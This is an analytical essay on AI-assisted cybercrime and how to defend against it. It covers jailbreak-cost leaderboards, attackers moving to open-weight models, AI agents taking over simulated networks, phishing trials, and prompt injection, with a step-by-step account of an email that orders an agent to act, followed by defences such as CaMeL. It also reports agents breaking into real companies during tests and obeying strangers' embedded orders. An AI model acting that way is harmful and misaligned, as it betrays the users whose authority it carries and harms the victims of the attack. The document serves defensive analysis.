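In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards for hacking alone at $24. More skilled attackers found the weaker models much easier to break. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and almost half were against Gemini.

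Xander Davies of AISI reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that a model's ability is only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the improvements he saw to engineering work. The time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though his team eventually broke every system it tested. FAR.AI similarly found that Grok 4.5 resisted biological requests better than Grok 4.3 but was no better in the other areas. Timm and colleagues think the success of Anthropic and OpenAI reflects more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards.

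A company with weak safeguards can improve them without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, because its competitors already use defences against every type of attack that worked. This is encouraging for people who would put the behaviour of AI systems first.

The two stronger models may still be vulnerable. The FAR.AI team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Such attacks cost more but can work better against strong defences. FAR.AI's automatic graders also missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so the counts for Gemini and Grok are probably too low. The team didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and it tested models only in conversation, without the software tools that agents use in real attacks.

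The $14,000 figure also cannot be applied to fraud. Davies needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A provider that protects its model very well against people planning bombings may, understandably, do far less to stop scammers posing as surgeons. The ranking may also be out of date. The security company F5 Labs places the newer Grok 4.7 third among the models it compares in its own *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*.

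Whether $58 would stop someone depends on who they are. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* that developers first estimate how much effort it takes to evade their safeguards, and then how much that effort would deter misuse. The hacker whose agents attacked more than 1,200 websites in the autumn of 2026 spent roughly $5,000 on tokens. Another $58 would have raised his costs by about 1%, while another $14,000 would have nearly quadrupled them.

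These are only illustrations, because the prices assume that he has FAR.AI's software, and FAR.AI regards them as a way to compare models, not as market prices. A merely curious teenager doesn't have that software, and even weak safeguards may put him off. The strength of one company's safeguards matters less against professional criminals if another model will do the same work.

### Whether criminals switch

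FAR.AI expects an attacker whose request is refused to try several other models. The attacker may eventually give up or attract attention, but if they find one model with weak safeguards, the strength of the others' safeguards hardly matters. This is plausible, but FAR.AI tested models and did not study how attackers behave.

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a hacking program that criminals and spies had used in several recent campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI analysed copies of the program under attackers' control. Those copies most often used Chinese models, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI explained that these models were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails against work that a user described as security testing.

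ARTEX makes switching models easy because it has no model of its own. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how the operator connects it to a model of their choice, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. An operator banned by one provider can change the configuration and continue with another.

All this shows that criminals have good substitutes, but it doesn't quite show that refusals drove criminals to use them. The attackers may never have tried Claude, and may simply have wanted something cheap. AISI calculated that, at the companies' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If price was the main reason, Anthropic's refusals had little influence on the choice.

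An attacker who uses an open-weight model may pay DeepSeek or another company to run it for him, and that company could monitor his account and ban him. But nobody can stop him permanently, because he can move to a different host or run the model himself.

For written fraud, criminals already have good enough substitutes for hosted models that refuse. Of the fourteen models in AISI's fraud study, the most helpful with ready-to-use material was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many home computers. Meta published the original in 2024. Romance scammers hardly need a better model, and refusals by hosted models come too late to keep this one from them.

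Hacking is different because the best models can do things that others can't. In July 2026 AISI compared two leading open-weight models with older closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the network attacks, which require many steps in a row, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

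AISI therefore estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

Other estimates are similar. The research organisation Epoch AI puts a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months for AI abilities in general.

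A single number doesn't show whether a model can do something reliably or has only done it once. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a simulated network of about 20 computers that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. The first model of any kind to succeed was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose result AISI had reported only three months earlier.

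The gap had almost closed by that measure, but the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. In a separate test involving 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, those models achieved the most serious kind of exploit for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work.

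One later comparison suggests a smaller gap. Vals, a company that tests AI models, had a DeepSeek model attack simulated corporate networks. The model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, according to *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* on the Russian website the-geek.ru. These are only two tests, and the models are probably further apart on harder work. But if the result holds more widely, restricting the best model to trusted users keeps less hacking capability from criminals than its developer might hope.

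### What a few months are worth

Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw. A business software company gets access to the model, spends two months finding and fixing these flaws in its program, and releases an update. The slowest customers take another three months to install it. If open models catch up after seven months, everyone has the update with two months to spare. If they catch up after four, the slowest customers are exposed for a month to anyone who downloads the new open model.

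The figures in this example are invented, but they show how the fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 months could make the difference between protecting every customer and leaving some exposed.

The delay also depends on the safeguards of every closed model that has the new ability. If one of these models is easy to jailbreak, criminals don't have to wait for an open model. FAR.AI's results suggest that this danger is real but don't establish how great it is. Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak, but the tests don't show whether it was as good at hacking as the models that resisted jailbreaking.

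In the later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI reported that both of these OpenAI models took over a simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This network was better protected than the earlier one, and the testers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer shouldn't get the same help.

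OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, one of similar ability should arrive between January and April 2027. AISI doesn't claim to know whether the lag will hold, and open models may take longer to match such a large jump. Even so, defenders would be unwise to count on having more than a few months.

A comparable open model couldn't break into every company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important differences between the test and real life. No people or AI systems responded to the attack, the target was small, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a successful run with GPT-6 Astra typically cost only $429. Safeguards that keep this ability from most criminals for even four months are worth having, if they don't also keep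 it from defenders.

### What bans achieve

Some attackers still use hosted commercial models despite the alternatives. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the person who attacked South Korean banks in autumn 2026 combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code. Attackers also used Claude in the 2025 spying campaign and in the break-ins by the inexperienced Indonesian attacker.

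People who distrust safeguards can reasonably call these cases failures. Anthropic has some of the strongest protection against jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, yet attackers got enough help from its products to break into real organisations. Some of the attackers used older models than the one FAR.AI tested, and FAR.AI didn't test agents. But victims still have to deal with attacks that use older models or agents.

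The same cases can support the opposite view. If free models were just as good, attackers would have little reason to use a product whose maker keeps records and can cut them off. Some still use Claude, which suggests that it is better or more convenient for part of the work. Members of criminal forums had complained that open models were slow and much less capable. As long as attackers prefer products like Claude, providers have a chance to catch them.

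Neither reading is complete, because most known cases involve attackers who had at least some success. A hacker who gives up after three refusals leaves no victims or stolen data for investigators to find. Counting successful attacks that used Claude therefore can't show what share of attempts its safeguards stopped. The FBI's finding that American models were the minority choice in the copies of ARTEX it examined does suggest that dependence on them is weakening.

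Speed is a more immediate problem for monitoring. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports the FBI's finding that some intrusions with ARTEX went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. If an analyst reviews the account the next morning, a ban comes too late for that victim, though it could still help others. The hacker with more than 1,200 targets spent days working through them, so losing his account on the first day might have spared hundreds of companies, at least until he connected his agents to another model. With a program such as ARTEX, that switch could be quick.

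Bans should do more to stop criminals who depend on one product or can't easily replace it. This may be true of a beginner who has learned to use only Claude Code, but it is less likely to be true of a spy agency, which can pay for many accounts and run its own models.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on misuse that they have detected and stopped. These reports contain details that nobody else has, but the companies choose which cases to describe and have an interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders can't see what the companies missed. For example, the low success rate of the 2025 spying campaign might reflect quick action by Anthropic, good security at the targets or mistakes by Claude, and Anthropic's figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

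Similarly, Mai and colleagues observe that incident reports in general rarely specify which models criminals used or how the existing defences performed. A count of banned accounts is also limited because one criminal can open several, and closing an account doesn't show whether he stopped, opened another or moved to DeepSeek.

Providers could publish more useful figures without revealing how they detect misuse, such as how long harmful accounts typically stay open, how often they warn a victim before any damage occurs, and how many banned customers they later catch again. Outside auditors could check a sample of cases. If most hackers lost access within an hour and rarely came back, monitoring would deserve a larger share of the money that now goes into refusals. If they usually kept access for a week, companies that might be attacked should assume that an AI provider won't stop an intruder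 in time.

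## Whether potential victims can be secured in time

If an AI provider doesn't stop an intruder in time, the organisation under attack has to do it. Some ordinary defences work very well, especially against stolen passwords. But many organisations don't have them, and attackers now exploit newly published software flaws much faster than most organisations install the fixes.

### What a second login check prevents

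Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, usually a code or a tap on the owner's phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, measured its effect on business accounts that used Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022.

Many victims of account theft change their password and tell nobody, so Microsoft can't simply count stolen accounts. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and found 1,525 break-ins on accounts with a second check and 15,195 on accounts without one. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate how many break-ins the reviews had missed. They concluded that intruders had got into 0.0079% of accounts with a second check and 1.0071% of those without, a 99.2% reduction in risk.

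That percentage depends heavily on the estimate of missed break-ins. The study's figures imply that the two groups of accounts were about the same size, and the specialists found ten times as many break-ins in the group without a second check. Adding the estimated missed break-ins increased this difference to more than a hundredfold. If the reviews had missed the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would have been about 90%. Organisations that require a second check are probably more careful in other ways too, which would also exaggerate the effect.

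Another part of the study largely avoids these problems. Among 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, the team found 7,861 that had a second login check and that an attacker had definitely tried to enter with the stolen password. The second check stopped 98.6% of these attacks, and little else can have stopped them, since the attackers already had the right password. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's own phone app in about 1%.

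The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the service, and the data are from before criminals had capable AI agents. An agent can try stolen passwords on far more accounts than a person can. At the study's failure rate, 10,000 stolen passwords would still open about 144 accounts.

Attackers can also trick people into handing over the code. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. AI makes targeted attacks cheaper, so the 76% may be a better guide to the future than the 99%. Passkeys should do better against fake login pages because the user has no code to give away. A passkey is a secret stored on the user's device that works only with the genuine website.

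### Fewer insurance claims, for several possible reasons

Britain's government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have all five of its basic defences: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malicious software. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark claimed that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than others. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%, from the NCSC's review of 2023.

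Neither figure shows how many attacks the defences prevented. An organisation that applies for a certificate probably has someone who cares about security, and might have suffered fewer break-ins anyway. Insurance claims can also be low for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, says the certificate often comes with free insurance. A small firm may not claim because it has forgotten about the policy, or because the policy doesn't cover much.

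According to CyberSmart, 80% of the people surveyed for the government's evaluation agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. But this is the opinion of people who had already chosen to get certified. A better test would be to randomly choose half of the firms that want the certificate, pay for them to get it now, and compare break-ins between the two halves over the following year.

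The scheme may still be good value. Even if these problems account for half of the 92%, certification would prevent nearly half of all claims, using measures that most security experts recommend anyway.

### Who goes without

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held the certificate at the end of February 2024, less than 1% of the more than 5 million that were eligible. The rest are not all defenceless, since many are people who work alone and others have good defences without a certificate. But the scheme has clearly not reached most of the small firms it could help.

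Second login checks are much more common. The numbers in the Microsoft study imply that about half of the accounts had one in 2022, and criminals look for the accounts that don't. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) covers a report by the security company Rapid7 on the break-ins it investigated in 2025. The intruder got in through a genuine account with no second check in 44% of them, and through a software flaw in 25%. Rapid7's clients aren't typical of all organisations, but the result suggests that a lot of crime still depends on victims lacking a cheap, well-tested defence.

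Hospitals can be harmed by weak security at another organisation. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system at Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. Andrew Witty, then head of its parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress that the system had no second login check. The attack disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the country.

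Local government has similar weaknesses. In 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner reprimanded the London borough of Hackney over a 2020 ransomware attack that affected at least 280,000 residents. The council had failed to apply a security update to all its devices and had left an insecure password on an unused account. These two cases don't show how common such lapses are. Neither attacker needed AI, but an AI agent can search for the same lapses in thousands of organisations at once.

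IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary criminals couldn't already do, but they worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost. This supports the view that familiar defences remain useful against AI-assisted attacks. It also means that an organisation that has avoided harm by luck can't expect to keep avoiding it.

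### The race after a repair

When a software maker releases a security update, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what was fixed, then work out how to attack computers that haven't installed the update. This used to take considerable skill. AI now makes it easier, according to Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who is quoted in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter.

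On 31 August 2026, according to Ezra and Zhang, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a program that schools and offices use to manage printers. The agents wrote code to exploit two flaws published four days earlier, and broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting work. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. Even a school that installed updates every week could have been too late. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so stronger safeguards at the leading American companies would not have prevented the attack.

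Besides Rapid7, several sources have measured how quickly attackers exploit flaws or defenders patch them. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) gives figures from the Zero Day Clock website, The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* gives figures from Verizon, and Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) gives figures from the security company Synack. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports the longest delay.

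| Who measured it | What they timed | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | From discovery of a flaw to its first known use in an attack (mean) | Nearly a year in 2021 | Just over a day in 2026 |
| Rapid7 | From publication of a flaw to its listing by the US government as exploited (median) | 8.5 days | 5 days in 2025 |
| Synack | How long its customers took to fix flaws (mean) | 63 days in 2024 | 38 days in 2025 |
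| Verizon | How long organisations took to finish installing repairs (median) | 32 days | 43 days in 2025 |
| Moody's | How long organisations took to fix flaws that attackers were known to exploit (median) | None given | 87 days in 2026 |

The rows can't be compared precisely, because the companies looked at different flaws and organisations. Synack's customers pay to have their systems tested, so they probably fix flaws faster than most organisations. They still took more than a month on average, while attackers often need less than a week.

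The Zero Day Clock probably exaggerates the change. It counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. A flaw published in 2026 that nobody exploits until 2028 isn't in the data yet, but a flaw from 2021 with the same delay is. Recent averages therefore look shorter than they will turn out to be. Rapid7's figures may have a milder version of the same problem.

Most flaws also never lead to an attack that anyone notices. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google found evidence of attacks for only 0.23% of the flaws published between January and August 2026. Software makers and researchers published 10,740 flaws in August. At that rate, attackers would use about 25 of them, and a firm that knew which 25 could repair those first and the rest later.

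Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and suspects that attackers are using AI to study published fixes. AI research tools also tend to find the kind of flaw that attackers want. One such tool discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more groups did so within a week.

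Even website owners who install every update immediately can be attacked before a fix is available. In October 2026, details leaked of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and attackers started trying to exploit them before the official fix was released. Ezra and Zhang put the gap at 12 hours, while The Costa Rica News put it at four days.

The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. A large technology company might manage that, but a hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it on machines that patients depend on. Many organisations may find it more realistic to follow the NCSC's other advice, which is to take systems off the public internet if they don't need to be there and put the rest behind a login that outsiders can't reach. A remote attacker then can't use a flaw in a printer server, for example,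 even if nobody has fixed it.

### Attacks on simulated companies

None of this shows how well a defended network would withstand attacks by the best AI models, but AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges, give some idea. A complete attack on the 20-computer range, which Kimi K3 took over in one of ten attempts, requires 32 steps.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have helped. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.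 It also completed three of ten attacks on a simulated industrial control system, which the earlier version had never done. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the 32-step attack in AISI's later tests.

The simulated company had no staff looking for intruders and no defensive tools, and the test did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The result is still worrying because many real networks are small and weakly defended.

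The harder range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved later in the year answers part of this objection. It had a separate, locked-down computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection against malicious software. The newer model typically took 15.4 hours, and the older one 42.6. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the newer model's typical cost per success as $168, well under half the older model's.

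But the error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without a login, so the test shows what an intruder could do after getting past the outer defences. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models' only goal was to recover the main administrator's password in scrambled form.

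Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, called the result a significant step up but not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Help Net Security reports that he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

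The most important omission from both ranges is active defenders. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed by a security team, and the models didn't try to hide their activity because they had no reason to. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes simulations in which AI agents also defend the network, and these defenders significantly reduced the attackers' success. If that holds in real companies, constant monitoring could be more valuable than another layer of preventive security. Small firms, schools and councils are the least likely to be able to afford it, although AI defenders may eventually make it cheaper.

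### When cheap flaw-finding helps defenders

Defenders and attackers can both use AI to find flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more in the same technology, attackers often benefit at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more unrepaired flaws. This advantage disappears as both sides come to search almost everywhere, because defenders have then already found nearly everything the attackers find.

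Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, *p*, of finding each one. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and the defenders don't, which gives 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws. This number rises until *p* reaches one half and then falls.

The calculation assumes that everyone installs a repair as soon as it exists. Now suppose that attackers study every repair and use it against a computer that never updates. On that computer they can exploit the flaws the defenders found as well as those the defenders missed:

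| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws usable against an up-to-date computer | Flaws usable against a computer that never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |

The numbers are invented, and real attackers and defenders don't search equally well or at random. But the example shows that better flaw-finding can eventually make careful organisations safer while making careless ones much less safe. Whether AI helps defence overall then depends largely on how many organisations install updates and how fast.

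In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson used mathematical models of phishing and of finding and repairing software flaws. They found that better methods of finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating the writing of attacks was more useful than automating the writing of repairs. They also found that installing repairs faster could matter more than either.

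This also limits Mozilla's hope that developers will eventually remove every defect from their software. That could well happen for a browser that updates itself, but it is much less likely for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer supports it.

### A head start for defenders

Letting defenders search for vulnerabilities first can improve their chances. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, while withholding it from the public. In June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and relax the model's cyber safeguards through a comparable programme, Daybreak.

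Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are free programs that volunteers often maintain and whose code anyone can read. By May, Anthropic had reported far fewer flaws to the maintainers than it had found, and they had fixed fewer still. The figures for reports and repairs come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Anthropic updated its public list in September, and Garrity (2026) checked it in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

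| Open-source flaws | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model, mostly unconfirmed | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's list, 421 on its dashboard |

Garrity stresses that maintainers had fixed less than 1% of all the flaws found. That is a harsh measure, since they can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. They had fixed between 8% and 17% of the flaws they knew about, depending on which of Anthropic's totals is right. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, couldn't reconcile the two totals.

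He also found that the model overrates the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had judged, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers called 51.3% serious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that there is "something fishy" about the data in the May report and objects that Anthropic expects outsiders to trust figures they can't check.

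The low number of repairs is probably due at least partly to the work each one takes. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. Then a volunteer has to design a repair that doesn't break anything. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that search their own code are much faster. According to Anthropic, business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

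Funding software maintainers may now prevent more crime than building a better model for finding flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and an attacker with a similar model may find it in the meantime. After a repair is released, users still have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

Programmes like Glasswing secure software by restricting access to an AI model, so they don't belong to either side of the debate. Most defenders don't get access and have to wait for the repairs to reach them.

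### When the target is a person

Glasswing does not stop employees from believing a convincing email. The best experiments on how well AI can write such emails are by the researcher Fredrik Heiding and his colleagues, who sent phishing emails to volunteers and counted how many clicked the link.

In a trial published in 2023 with 112 participants, between 30% and 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote by hand, following a set of rules about what makes a message credible. The next trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), had 101 participants in four groups. An AI system searched the internet for information about each person and wrote an email based on what it found. 54% of recipients clicked on these emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. The share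 was 56% when a person checked and improved the AI's work, and 12% for an ordinary mass phishing email.

The trial shows that personal emails work much better than generic ones and that AI can now write them without help, so a criminal who used to spend half an hour studying one victim can have software study thousands. The trial can't show that AI equals experts, because with only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

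After clicking a phishing link, a victim still has to type in a password or open a file before losing money, and a passkey or a good browser may prevent the damage. The same trial found that a language model could recognise well over 90% of phishing emails, including some that looked harmless to people. Email companies can use such models to detect phishing even if criminals have the same ones.

Such defences don't help when the victim has authority to send money and does so willingly. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's finance chief in London. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting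 head office. Arup said none of its systems had been compromised.

Better software security would probably have made no difference and, if the criminals used other tools for the video, neither would a chatbot that refused to write fraudulent emails. A call-back to the finance chief would have exposed the fraud before the first transfer. A rule requiring a second person to approve large payments might have too, provided that person hadn't been on the same video call. Because these checks are procedural, they don't get weaker as deepfakes improve. But people skip them when the boss seems to be in a hurry, which is why criminals invent secret and urgent deals.

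Banks can protect customers by delaying suspicious payments. Since October 2024, British law has let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. For the building firm about to pay a false $48,000 invoice, three days might be enough for the real timber merchant to ask where the money was. But holds also delay honest customers' urgent payments when they look suspicious, so banks can't hold every payment.

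AI may help banks choose which transfers to stop. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Because criminals can make such calls, confirming a transfer by phone works only if the bank or the clerk places the call.

Britain has also made banks share the losses since October 2024. Its Payment Systems Regulator requires them to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to a criminal, up to £85,000 per case, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The receiving bank often let the criminal open the account, and before the rule it had much less reason to prevent the fraud. Reimbursement doesn't recover the money from the criminal, and it could make some customers less careful, although a bank can refuse most customers who were grossly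 negligent. The rule covers only payments made within the United Kingdom by individuals, charities and very small businesses, so a company the size of Arup would still have to bear the loss itself.

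## When the AI agent is the intruder, or is turned against its owner

The Arup employee who sent $25 million to criminals had the authority to make the transfers, so the criminals didn't need to break into anything. If a company lets an AI agent read its mail or make its payments, criminals can try to deceive the agent too. Agents can also do damage with no criminal involved. In 2026, several agents broke into real companies when they were supposed to be taking tests.

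Both camps cite these events in support of their position. People who would secure systems first point to agents with too many permissions and poorly contained tests. People who would start with behaviour point to agents that obeyed strangers or kept attacking when they could have stopped. A useful question for each case is whether better security would have prevented it, better behaviour would have, or either would have been enough.

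### An email that gives orders

Suppose the secretary of a village choir has an AI agent that can read her email and send replies. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One is from a stranger who wants to join the choir, and it ends with a line asking any AI system reading the email to reply with a limerick about herring. The secretary would ignore the line or laugh at it, but her agent may well send the limerick.

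This is prompt injection, and it works like this:

1. The program around the model combines the developer's instructions, the secretary's request and the text of the emails into one long text.
2. The model predicts what should come next. Its training has taught it that an answer usually follows a request, and the stranger's line is a request.
3. The model outputs the name of the tool for sending email, along with a limerick.
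4. The program runs the tool, and the secretary may never find out.

The limerick is harmless, but the same trick could give the stranger the members' home addresses. Rescorla describes a malicious version in which an email makes an agent send the user's other messages to an attacker. A second login check on the mailbox would not help, because the agent has already logged in with its owner's permission.

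An older attack, SQL injection, shows why this is hard to fix. Someone types a database command into a box on a web page, such as the one for a customer's name, and a badly written site runs the command. The proper fix is to tell the database in advance which part is the command and which is the name, so that it never runs anything typed in the name box.

Language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix because a model only predicts the next piece of text. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that acts with somebody else's authority and can be tricked into using it for an attacker.

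He also worries that companies may face a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, because they are now adding language models to most of their software. People had known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, when SQL databases were already a core part of many websites. Safer methods became normal only after years of stolen data.

### Training the model or limiting the agent

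Developers can train a model to put its user's instructions ahead of any that appear in an email. They can also mark text that came from outside sources, and Microsoft found that this makes attacks harder. Both methods are meant to improve the agent's behaviour and can work most of the time. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

But a defense that works "most of the time" protects less well against criminals than against pranksters. If training made agents ignore planted orders 999 times in 1,000, that would probably be good enough for the choir. But a criminal who sent one email to each of 50,000 agents would still take over about 50 of them, and he could keep changing the wording until it worked more often. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always find another way to say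 the same thing. He advises people to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and to limit what happens when it does. Rescorla gives similar advice for agents in general. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to see the choir's membership list, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to send the list, however the email is worded.

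David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich one of the first major publications on defence by design. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. Suppose the secretary asks her agent to send Ben the rehearsal timetable that Anna emailed her.

1. The first model sees only the secretary's request. It writes a short program to find Anna's email, take out the timetable, look up Ben's address and send him the timetable.
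2. The second model reads Anna's email and picks out the timetable. It has no tools, so it can't send anything to anyone.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from and checks every action against fixed rules. One rule might forbid sending a private document to an address that appeared in somebody's email.

If someone has planted an order in Anna's email, the second model may still follow it, but the worst it can do is return the wrong text. The order can't add a step to the plan, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing the email. Ben might get the wrong text instead of a timetable, but the membership list won't be sent to anyone.

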